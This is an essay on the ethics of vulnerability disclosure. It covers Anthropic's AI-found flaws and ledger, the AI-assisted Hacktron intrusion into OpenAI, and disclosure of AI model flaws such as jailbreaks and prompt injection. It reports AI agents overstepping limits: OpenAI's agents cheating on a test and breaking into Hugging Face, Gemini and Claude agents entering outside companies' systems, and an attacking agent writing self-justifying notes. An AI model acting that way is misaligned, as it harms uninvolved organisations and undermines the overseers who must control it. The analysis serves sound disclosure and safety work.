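In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, gave selected firms early access to a model that found vulnerabilities far better than any publicly available model. Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and copy. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of 629 that they had patched. This search did not require breaking into anyone's computer, so the usual objections to uninvited testing hardly apply. It is harder to decide what to do about thousands of flaws that maintainers have no time to repair.

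### Early access for selected firms

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. Mosk (2026) describes how Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, works in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* Given a short instruction and a program, the model reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests its guesses and returns a report with a working exploit. Anthropic had not trained it for this, and the skill came from general improvements in its ability to reason about code and work unaided. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the model solved 73 percent of a set of expert hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. In three of ten attempts, it also completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, though nobody was defending the network.

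The 12 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic. They could use the model to defend their own software and open-source software. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, without naming them. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source security. The model would also help an attacker write exploits, and Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available.

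### What a copy can't show

In its open-source work Anthropic attacks only its own copies of a program, as Ines could have done by installing the dental software at home. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also covers closed-source software, but only where Anthropic has authorisation to test it. (A separate policy covers the flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.)

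But some flaws exist only on a live system. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer organisation that finds flaws and reports them to people who can fix them, investigated websites built on the commercial platforms Salesforce Experience Cloud and Mendix. According to its response team, DIVD CSIRT, some of these sites exposed sensitive data because of mistakes in their permission settings. Researchers could not find such a mistake by studying a fresh copy of either platform, because the operator made it when setting up the site.

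Other services run only on the maker's own machines. In August 2026 the institute published a flaw in the web portal of Sungrow, which makes inverters that convert the output of solar panels into usable current. A researcher, Harm van den Brink, had found that a customer could receive live data about other people's inverters. The power readings collected over 20 seconds added up to more than 400 megawatts. The finders suspected that someone could also change the inverters' settings, but they did not try because they feared doing damage. They were right to stop, because Sungrow could test the suspicion on its own equipment. One message from a stranger's inverter would have proved the leak, so 20 seconds of data was more than that proof required. But the total showed that the flaw might threaten the power supply as well as privacy, and power readings are much less private than dental notes.

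Even finding a flaw in a copy doesn't show which live systems have it. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, discuss two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. They point out that a flaw in one configuration of PHP may be absent from another, and that a server can keep running the old program after its owner has installed the patch. Owners have to check their own systems for the flaw.

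### Anthropic's deadlines and its ledger

For flaws that Anthropic reports before the end of 2026, it aims to publish details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first. From 1 January 2027 the deadline falls to 30 days for flaws rated critical or high, and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims for a deadline of seven days, which may be extended by seven more. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator and publishes when the deadline expires. Like Project Zero, it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It may also change deadlines in extenuating circumstances, such as an exceptionally complicated repair.

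Anthropic promises to label reports that come from AI and to include a suggested patch where it can. Before sending many findings to one project, it tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain. It also says that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each finding.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of hashes so that outsiders can check its record without the ledger helping attackers. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from its hash. Anthropic writes up each finding, publishes its hash with a date, and keeps the write-up secret. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the write-up, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard*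 (2026) says that hashes stay on the ledger even if the company withdraws the finding, which makes it harder to drop an embarrassing finding unnoticed.

The date beside each hash in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash, so an outsider can rely only on the day the hash first appeared in public. A hash also does not prove that a flaw is real or that the maintainer has heard about it. Syed and Khan make a similar point about their proposed tamper-proof disclosure records, which would show that somebody had recorded a claim but not that it was true.

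### 5,087 reports and 629 patches

By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected flaws, counted before anyone checks them. Anthropic (2026) reports that six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009, or 94.2 percent, to be real. The 6,009 include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, for example because they are in code that attackers can rarely reach. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, so the rate may not hold for unreviewed candidates.

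The outside firms' checks also covered fewer than half of the reports. Maintainers received 1,862 findings that the firms had confirmed. Anthropic sent them the other 3,225, or 63 percent of the total, without the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. It warns that these may include false alarms. Sending so many reports without that check is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement about human review, unless its own staff checked them or the word "generally" in that statement allows for many exceptions.

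Anthropic's figures for 22 May allow a comparison over a little more than five months.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch nearly tripled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over this period, while Anthropic reported about 21. At their patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws they already know about, even if Anthropic reported no more.

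The comparison is rough because many of the reports were only weeks old in November, and some will turn out to be false alarms or not worth fixing. Anthropic had also just removed many duplicates from its total, and the May figure may still contain some. The share of flaws patched within 90 days of each report would be a fairer measure. However, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and many users may not have installed it.

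Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability information, criticised the project in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* about three weeks after the ledger appeared. By then, ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic publishing them, and 168 more would pass it within a month. Garrity also thought the policy contradicted itself. Anthropic said it would share details as soon as a patch was out, but also that it would wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Anthropic could do both by first announcing that a flaw exists and later explaining how it works. But the policy doesn't specify what the first announcement contains, and the new version, which shortens the wait to 30 days, is no clearer.

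Some of Garrity's complaints are out of date. Anthropic has since updated the ledger several times, and it now lists the flaw from the original Glasswing announcement, which he had found missing. But his concern about the backlog has become more serious. He estimated from the pace of the first 60 days that working through all 23,019 candidates would take about 2.4 years. Anthropic has since found almost 15,000 more, and at its pace between May and November it would need about four years to report the rest. Not every candidate will deserve a report, but Garrity worried that attackers would find some of the real flaws first.

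### What a finder owes an overworked maintainer

By late August, the 90-day deadline had passed for all 1,596 reports Anthropic had made up to 22 May. Maintainers had patched only 629 flaws in total by November, so at least 967 of those reports, less any duplicates and false alarms, still had no patch. Publishing them all on time would help attackers exploit hundreds of flaws that users could not yet fix, but making an exception for every late patch would make the deadline meaningless.

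Sending a good patch with each report might help maintainers keep up. Suppose two volunteers maintain a project and can repair five flaws a month, and a finder has discovered 60. If the finder reports them all at once with a 90-day deadline, the volunteers repair 15 in time and the other 45 become public without a patch. If the finder reports five a month, the volunteers can meet every deadline, but the last flaw stays unrepaired for a year, and someone else may find it first. If the finder sends a good patch with each report, and the volunteers can check 20 patches a month, they finish all 60 within three months.

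A company that reports flaws by the thousand should supply as much of the repair as it can and report the most dangerous flaws first. It knows that volunteer maintainers can't match the scale of its search, and when it sets a date on which it will publish whatever they haven't repaired, its warnings become demands on their time. One could argue that the finder owes the volunteers nothing, since it did not write the faulty code and a true warning is a favour. That argument is convincing when somebody like Ines sends a single report, but less convincing when a company sends thousands with a deadline.

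Anthropic accepts part of this responsibility by suggesting patches and agreeing on a pace. Its $4 million in donations is small compared with the task. Spread over the 5,087 reported flaws, it comes to less than $800 each, which pays for perhaps a day of a skilled programmer's time. Free use of its models may also help if maintainers write patches with them, but somebody still has to check the results. The companies that earn money from free software arguably owe its maintainers even more than Anthropic does, because they have benefited from unpaid work for years.

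Nobody independently checked some of the reports, and Syed and Khan argue that a private report and a public notice need different evidence. A plausible but unconfirmed finding may justify a private message, since the maintainer can investigate it and loses only some time if it is wrong. Publishing it could alarm users over nothing or lead them to switch off software they need. Researchers should therefore not publish an unconfirmed finding just because a deadline has passed.

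Delay also carries risk. In October 2026 the PHP developers released patches for the two flaws that Syed and Khan discuss, which researchers had studied with the help of AI. Amazon's cloud company had seen attempts to exploit the flaws before they became public, though it was unsure whether any had succeeded.

### Mosk's comparison of firms with and without the model

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, studied how early access affected the firms that received it. He used public records of vulnerabilities, which usually name the affected company and the finder, and catalogues of flaws that attackers have exploited. He compared the change in disclosures after the launch at the 12 launch partners and IBM with the change at technology firms that never had access to the model. Looking only at the change among firms with access could mislead, because other firms were also getting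 better AI tools. If disclosures rose by 40 a month in the first group and by four in the second, for example, he would attribute the difference of 36 to the model.

Mosk's main comparison group is Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo. Anthropic had already barred companies based in China or under majority Chinese ownership from all its models. As a check, he also used large firms outside China, but only up to May, because Anthropic extended access to many more organisations in June.

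The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, adding about 36 flaws per firm per month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, so the increase was not limited to trivial ones. They also repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. This repair speed is compatible with the backlog in Anthropic's figures because large companies can assign paid staff to a sudden increase in repairs, which most open-source maintainers can't.

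The change also affected independent researchers who work for bug bounties, none of whom had access to the model. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were just as likely as before to be active in any month. Mosk concludes that they stayed in the market and moved to code that had not been searched with the model.

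Third, Mosk finds that before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Relative to the large firms outside China, the share exploited within three months fell by a similar proportion, but the number exploited did not change.

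Mosk's result suggests that the additional disclosures gave attackers little they could use, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Suppose a firm used to disclose 1,000 flaws, of which attackers exploited 14, and now discloses 2,500, of which they still exploit 14. The share exploited has fallen from 1.4 percent to less than 0.6 percent, but customers face as many exploited flaws as before.

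That is good evidence against the fear that disclosure helps attackers, at least when a large firm discloses flaws in its own products and can fix them quickly. It is much weaker evidence about flaws that become public before a patch exists, as happened with Dirty Frag and as can happen when a maintainer misses Anthropic's deadline. Attackers presumably had weaker models than the Glasswing firms during the study, and they may be able to use each disclosure more effectively once they have better ones.

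The fall was mainly in zero-days. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when the firm disclosed it fell by about 70 percent relative to the Chinese firms and 60 percent relative to the large firms elsewhere. Mosk thinks the model was finding flaws that attackers had not yet discovered. Repairing those flaws prevented attacks only if attackers would eventually have discovered them, and any attacks that would have come the following year are too late to appear in a study of the first few months.

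Mosk acknowledges several limits. He can count only the flaws that firms disclosed, and disclosures depend on decisions to check and publish as well as on discovery. Anthropic did not choose its partners at random. Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. They also have their own AI tools, so he measures the advantage of Mythos over those tools, not the effect of AI as a whole. He looked for signs that China had tightened disclosure around the launch and found none, since Chinese firms published more of their own flaws afterwards. His records show when a company issued a patch, but not whether users installed it.

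### Who was left out

Anthropic had a good reason to limit access at first. If it had released the model to everyone at once, thieves could have started writing exploits while maintainers were still testing their first patches. The chosen firms make operating systems, browsers and network equipment that other organisations depend on, so their repairs also protect people who have never heard of Glasswing, including many in China.

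Still, someone with a Lenovo laptop got less of this protection than someone with an Apple one, and had no say in it. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control imposed by a private company. *The Menlo Report* asks researchers to consider how benefits and burdens are distributed, and nationality is a poor reason for leaving an ordinary user exposed. The defence is that a company under a hostile state's control might have to share the model with that state, which could use it to attack others. This justifies withholding the model, but not withholding information about flaws in those companies' products. The excluded firms do benefit indirectly, because their products also contain open-source software and some independent researchers turned to code from outside the Glasswing firms.

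It is reasonable to fear that attackers will move on to firms without the model, as burglars may move on to a house without an alarm. If they had, exploited flaws should have become less common at the Glasswing firms relative to large firms outside the project, but Mosk found no such change. However, the comparison ends in May, so attackers had little time to adjust.

Independent researchers have a simpler complaint. Many had helped secure the same companies' products for years, and they now had to compete with internal teams that had a much better tool. Anthropic could have vetted some of them individually, as it and OpenAI do for access to less restricted versions of their public models. A list of vetted researchers would have some of the faults of Britain's proposed accreditation, but it would be fairer than excluding all independent researchers.

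The head start is also easier to defend because it was short. Anthropic widened access after eight weeks, but it did not name the organisations it added in June, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose those whose users most needed protection.

### The break-in at the Dutch institute

Anyone who collects unpatched flaws also has to protect them from theft. On 24 September 2026 the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure noticed suspicious activity on its systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, reports that the attackers used two zero-days in Zammad, the institute's helpdesk software. They gained complete control of the server within seconds, reached other services and copied data. The institute had divided its network into separate parts, which kept them from going further. Touil (2026), in *DIVD Breach Exposed 15,409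 Emails From Its CSIRT Ticket System*, puts the number of exposed email addresses at 15,409.

The institute believes that an AI agent carried out the attack, because the attackers' scripts contained notes justifying the actions and arguing that they were not really phishing (tricking people with fake messages). The institute thought a human attacker would not have bothered to write such notes. Spafford's advice not to trust an intruder's account of what he did evidently applies to AI agents as well.

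DIVD CSIRT opened a separate case on the flaws in Zammad found during its investigation, and the institute urged all Zammad users to update the software or take it offline. The break-in exposed flaws and may have led to repairs, much as Morris's defenders said of his worm, but the attackers were hardly benefactors, since they took the data and it was the institute that warned users.

Lahousse (2026), in *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD*, writes that the institute identified the attack tool as ARTEX, which a security company also linked to an incident in Belgium. Nobody has reported that the attackers obtained details of unpatched flaws, and they may not have been looking for any. But the institute does hold such details. HSD Foundation's *The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is Doing Good* (2021) recounts that the institute's researchers privately reported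 a flaw to the software company Kaseya, which had not fixed it by the time of a large ransomware attack. Cases can also stay open for a long time, and one about solar equipment lasted 841 days. A thief who reached the right files could learn about flaws that their finders had kept secret.

Anthropic's collection would be a far more valuable target. In November it included 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch. The outside firms had also confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they had passed on to maintainers. Some of these were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it has lacked the capacity to report many real ones. Six security firms and the maintainers of 680 projects also hold parts of the collection, and Syed and Khan note that people can leak information they were entitled to receive.

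Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone steals Anthropic's whole collection of write-ups. That is close to the chance that outsiders will rediscover any given flaw, which RAND estimates at 5.7 percent a year for zero-days. But a theft would expose thousands of flaws at once rather than a few at a time, and maintainers who patch three a day could not keep up. This is a reason to report flaws sooner and to avoid keeping all the write-ups in one place. The reports could still be stolen, though, if they wait for months in a volunteer's mailbox, which may be easier to break into than Anthropic's servers.

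## The researchers who broke into OpenAI in July 2026

On 25 July 2026, three researchers broke into the help forum of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and from there into the accounts of several employees. To prove how much access they had, they proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code, then stopped. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem the same day and later paid the researchers $6,500, although its bug bounty excluded the forum.

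### From a help forum to internal code

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini work at Hacktron AI, a company that sells security testing. They published their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), on 13 September under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob.

OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a program for online discussions, and the company that makes Discourse also hosts the forum. Visitors can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers suspected that whoever controlled the forum could misuse this sign-in to reach other OpenAI services.

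On 23 July they asked Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, to inspect a copy of the Discourse software. Claude found that an image-handling component lacked some security fixes. The component's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier but had not described the change as a security repair, so defenders did not notice that they needed it, and the version of Linux underneath the forum never received it. Dirty Frag had also been patched quietly, but an attacker still found the flaw.

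The Hacker News (2026) reports that the three then used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, to combine this flaw with a second one in OpenAI's own login system. Hacktron's timeline for 25 July is in universal time, and the table adds the time in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

| Universal time | San Francisco | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | 10–11 p.m., Friday | The researchers take control of the forum |
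| 08:00–10:00 | 1–3 a.m., Saturday | They report to OpenAI through its bug bounty |
| 13:30–15:30 | 6:30–8:30 a.m. | They enter an employee's account, propose the change to the code, update the report, message friends at OpenAI and stop |
| 22:49 | 3:49 p.m. | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the problem |

The proposed change was a pull request, which takes effect only if somebody accepts it. The researchers created it using the employee's access to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which was connected to the internal code. They say they chose this proof to avoid learning anything sensitive.

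They also told Discourse on 25 July, though they don't give the hour. Discourse replied on Sunday, had a fix ready on Monday and published a warning on Tuesday. Hacktron then waited 47 days to publish its account, longer than the 30 days Project Zero gives users to install a patch. Some Discourse users may have needed the extra time, because those who ran their own forums had to rebuild them. An ordinary update might have left the faulty component in place.

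### What the bounty allowed

When OpenAI paid the researchers on 1 September, it told them that testing the forum "was explicitly excluded from our bug bounty program". It added that the award recognised "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse".

The exclusion makes sense because the servers belonged to Discourse, and OpenAI had no right to invite strangers to attack them. OpenAI's bounty programme covered security bugs in ChatGPT and listed some third-party targets when it opened in 2023, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A researcher might therefore have expected to be allowed to test some outside services, but not one that OpenAI had specifically ruled out.

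The researchers reached OpenAI's login system by breaking into the forum. They could argue that they were really testing the login system, and that OpenAI accepted this part of the work by paying for it, but permission to test one system does not include permission to break into another company's system to reach it. Discourse runs its own bounty, but even if its rules had allowed the break-in, Discourse could not have given anyone permission to enter OpenAI accounts.

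The researchers say that anybody who signed in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT account, along with any email or other services connected to it. OpenAI can invite people to test its login system, and it can probably consent to the use of an employee's work account. It has much less right to consent on behalf of customers, who may have told ChatGPT about private matters such as a divorce. The researchers say they entered only employees' accounts, which was better than entering customers' accounts, but OpenAI's remarks don't suggest that it had agreed to this beforehand.

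OpenAI paid the $6,500 for information it could use, and the payment does not amount to permission either. If a later reward could make an intrusion permissible, researchers could not know whether they were allowed to break in until after they had done it.

### Minimum proof

Someone who tests another person's system should do no more than is needed to show that a flaw is real. CISA and its partners recommend much the same limit for invited tests, and it matters even more when it is unclear whether the tester was invited. Under this principle of minimum proof, the limit depends on what the tester already knows, so it changes from one step of the Hacktron intrusion to the next.

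The researchers didn't need anyone's permission to inspect a copy of the Discourse software. A working exploit against that copy would have been enough to show the company the flaw, and the company could then have checked its own servers, including the one that hosted OpenAI's forum.

The researchers had a better reason to enter the live forum. Nobody can install OpenAI's login system on their own computer, and the researchers needed control of a site that the system trusted in order to test their suspicion. They could still have shown Discourse and OpenAI the first flaw and asked for a test site to look for the second, but they instead took administrative control of a forum that held other people's accounts.

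Once they controlled the forum, one of the three could have signed in with his own account and let the other two try to take it over, which would have proved the login flaw without involving a stranger. They may have done something similar, because they write in their timeline that they had confirmed the effect on other OpenAI products before they sent the first report. Hours later they entered the employee's account, which they say they did to demonstrate "the practical impact", although by their own timeline they already knew the flaw was real.

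Their introduction also speaks of several employees' accounts. One would have been enough, and each additional account exposed another person's conversations.

The pull request was the most careful part of the intrusion. It left a record in OpenAI's system that staff could use to verify the access, so the researchers did not have to copy any code to prove it. This was far more restrained than collecting 114,000 email addresses from AT&T. But OpenAI still had to find out what else the researchers might have done with the accounts.

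### The case for going further

A flaw in a help forum sounds minor. A company with hundreds of reports to read will deal first with the ones whose consequences it can see, and it may dismiss a sentence like "this could expose your internal code" as exaggeration. AI has made this worse by making such sentences easier to write. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026), published the day before the intrusion, reported that GitHub, which hosts software projects, had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. The researchers also could not be sure how far the flaw reached until they tried it, since OpenAI might have protected its employees' accounts with another check.

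An earlier report about Codex gives this worry some support. The Zero Day Initiative (2026), which buys vulnerabilities and reports them to makers, told OpenAI about a flaw in February. In April OpenAI said it could reproduce the behaviour, but a week later it rejected the report as outside the scope of its bounty. The Initiative replied that it wanted a date for the fix, not a reward, and then gave notice that it would publish. This shows that a company can confuse whether to pay for a flaw with whether to fix it. It is weaker evidence for dramatic demonstrations, because OpenAI had already reproduced the behaviour and objected on other grounds.

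Hacktron had faced no such refusal. The researchers entered the employee's account less than six hours after their first report, before 9 a.m. on a Saturday in San Francisco. OpenAI may have had security staff awake then, but it had hardly had time to dismiss the report.

The escalation may still have sped up the repair, since OpenAI confirmed its fix about seven hours after the researchers stopped. Anyone who found the flaw before it was fixed could have taken over accounts, so a repair even a few hours sooner would have reduced the risk. But the researchers also messaged friends at OpenAI that morning, which may have done as much to get the company's attention. They could have sent those messages before escalating. A friend could have woken the right person and perhaps obtained permission to use an employee's account.

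A researcher in this position can report the minimum needed to prove the flaw, say what the next step would probably reveal, and ask the company to allow that step or take it itself. OpenAI's own engineers could have checked whether an employee's account led to the internal code without intruding on anyone. If a company refuses for months, the researcher can publish a warning, as the Zero Day Initiative did. Publication is also risky, but it doesn't involve going through a stranger's account.

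### Who answers for an AI agent

Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, argues that people chose the target and took the decisive steps, while the AI helped write an exploit. He slightly understates Claude's part, because Claude also found the missing security fixes. But he is right that people made the decisions. Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini chose to move from a copy of the forum to the live one, and from there to an employee's account. They are as responsible for those steps as if they had written all the code themselves.

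Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent takes such a step unasked. Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pedhapati explains in *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face* that a model was attempting a hacking exercise and cheated. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June and that staff had decided the test could continue. A month before the alarm, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to.

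OpenAI set the task, controlled the agents' environment and could have stopped the test, though nobody there told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could authorize its own evaluation, but that authorization did not cover Hugging Face's servers, for the same reason that its bounty could not cover Discourse's.

Responsibility is more divided in Google's case. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes reports that the security company Irregular was testing Google's Gemini when a bug in the test environment gave the agents access to the internet. The agents entered three real companies' systems, and Google says they stopped when they worked out that the systems were real. Irregular was responsible for the environment, but Google could have insisted on a check that it was cut off from the internet. Stopping probably limited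 the damage, but the agents had already broken in.

Anthropic's models also entered the systems of three outside companies undetected during tests, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reports. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) notes that Anthropic found no sign that its models were cheating, whereas OpenAI's were. This difference matters much more to anyone trying to train a safer model than to the companies whose systems the agents entered, which had not agreed to either kind of test.

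After these incidents, people who use agents to look for flaws can foresee that an agent might enter the wrong system. They should limit the agent to named machines, make it ask before using another person's account, and watch it closely enough to stop it. Morris released a program that he could not stop, and anyone who gives an unsupervised agent access to the internet repeats his mistake. If an agent escapes despite sensible precautions, the person who launched it deserves less blame but should still warn the victims and help pay for the clean-up.

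### What vetting can do

AI makers can also try to control who gets the most capable tools. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its arrangements for approved security users and announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that helps more readily with authorised research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

Vetting is much better at establishing who a user is than whether they have permission to attack a particular server. Hacktron is a real security company and would probably pass vetting. Its request that Claude inspect a copy of Discourse was proper, and a Discourse employee might have made the same one. The work became an intrusion only when the researchers used the result on the live forum.

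An AI maker could require evidence of permission before its model touches a live system. This would help when the model carries out the attack itself, but someone could still use it to develop an exploit on a copy of the system and then run the exploit by hand. Vetting users would still make misuse easier to trace, and the maker could withdraw access from people who exceed their permission.

### What a $6,500 award encourages

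OpenAI raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Hacktron received 6.5 percent of that maximum for finding a route to OpenAI's internal code.

Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* describes an earlier project in which Pedhapati used Claude to build an exploit for an outdated browser component. He spent $2,283 on AI fees and about 20 hours of his time, for a total cost of roughly $6,283. If the OpenAI work had cost the same, the award would have left the three researchers $217 between them. The real costs may have been quite different, but a researcher who expects to earn so little may stop looking for flaws, and a dishonest one may look for another buyer.

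A low award also makes publicity more important. A company that sells security testing can win customers with a story about hacking OpenAI, and reaching the internal code makes a better story than stopping at a forum and reporting the flaw. Hacktron's interest in publicity was less troubling than MedSec's interest, because Hacktron could wait for the repair and still get the attention it wanted. But it still gave Hacktron a reason to go further than was needed to prove the flaw existed.

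OpenAI had a reason to keep the award small, though. Other researchers would have taken a large payment as a sign that they could ignore an exclusion if they found something impressive.

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its rates in November, to up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its main products and up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional ones. OpenAI promised to pay the difference on awards from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's award was older than that. The new scheme also pays more for high-quality reports, and OpenAI says a good proof should demonstrate a flaw's impact. This helps engineers, but it also rewards researchers for going a step further into somebody's account. OpenAI could avoid this by having its own staff assess the impact and basing the payment on their assessment, so that researchers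 would not be paid less for stopping early.

Hacktron's larger reward may have been a later agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI announced on 2 November that researchers from another firm, Cathedral, would test its defences. Four days later it announced that Hacktron would examine the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*. Other firms may conclude that an uninvited break-in is a good way to win a client. The agreement gives Hacktron OpenAI's permission for the kind of work it did in July, but a test that reaches a server run by another company, such as Discourse, will also need that company's permission.

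## Reporting flaws in AI models, from a 2024 trial to FLARE-AI

The Hacktron researchers broke into the software around OpenAI's models, and OpenAI repaired its part in a day. Many other faults lie in how a model behaves, and people come across them without breaking into anything. For example, lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot made up, and the false citations harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts.

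*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw broadly, as behaviour or conditions that allow a breach of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition covers ordinary vulnerabilities, court cases invented by a model, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

### How far the comparison with software goes

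Some AI flaws closely resemble vulnerabilities. For example, an AI agent reading a customer's email could be hijacked by a message from an attacker and send the attacker the customer's files. This case involves an attacker, a victim and a company that can fix the flaw, so it makes sense to tell the company privately first. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of such attacks, but only if the attacks work at least half the time.

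OpenAI needs a threshold because a model can give a safe answer to a question one day and a dangerous answer to the same question the next. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that Google's staff can't always tell whether a report is wrong, whether they are testing it incorrectly, or whether the behaviour appears only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, someone who tries 20 times has an 82 percent chance of never seeing it, and would need about 300 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Companies therefore need more time to confirm a report, and a finder who publishes after one alarming answer may mislead people about how common the problem is.

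A rare failure can still be dangerous. If an attack on an agent works one time in ten, it falls well below OpenAI's threshold, but an attacker who tries it ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

A second difference is that there may be no complete patch. Brown and Jaycox write that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and that preventing them all may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims can be true, since blocking one class leaves the others. An embargo that lasts until the repair is complete might therefore never end. A fixed deadline is better, provided the finder can then disclose that the flaw exists and how serious it is without publishing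 the prompts.

Companies that run a model on their own servers have one advantage over most software makers. Every user gets a change to the model at once, so there is no need to wait a further 30 days for people to install it. However, Brown and Jaycox warn that a flaw can disappear and later return as a model's training changes, so someone has to keep testing for it.

This advantage disappears when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old copies, and people who want the flaw will keep them. Delaying publication then protects only those who switch to the new version, while a published method helps attackers for as long as the old copies exist. The heart implant that nobody can patch poses a similar problem, but companies building products on the weights can often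 add their own filters, so a finder has good reason to warn them privately.

The same flaw can also affect several companies' models. If a finder tells only one company and publishes once that company has fixed the flaw, the other companies' users are exposed. All the affected companies need to know before publication, as the Linux distributions did with Dirty Frag, although each additional recipient could leak the flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the finder can't rely on the first company to warn the others.

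Finally, many AI flaws involve no intruder. Telling the public that a chatbot invents court cases gives criminals almost nothing they can use, and it warns lawyers to check their citations. The case for keeping such flaws secret is very weak, and the only good reason to delay a report is to make sure it is right.

### The OLMo trial of August 2024

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee) proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to these wider flaws. In August 2024, organisers at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried out the idea on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the point of view of the panel that judged the reports.

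Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports. The organisers had written a description of OLMo, called a model card, and deliberately exaggerated in it, for example by saying that the model suited all common uses. Participants had to show that OLMo fell short of this description. The panel considered whether each problem was important, supported by the evidence and inconsistent with the model card. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts in which the model had behaved well. The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

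Most participants submitted jailbreaks, often a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The panel rejected many of these because any model fails sometimes, and the panel wanted evidence of systematic failure. Suppose that, according to a model card, a filter stops 95 percent of harmful requests. One request getting through is consistent with that claim, but if 40 out of 200 get through, instead of the expected ten or so, the claim is almost certainly wrong.

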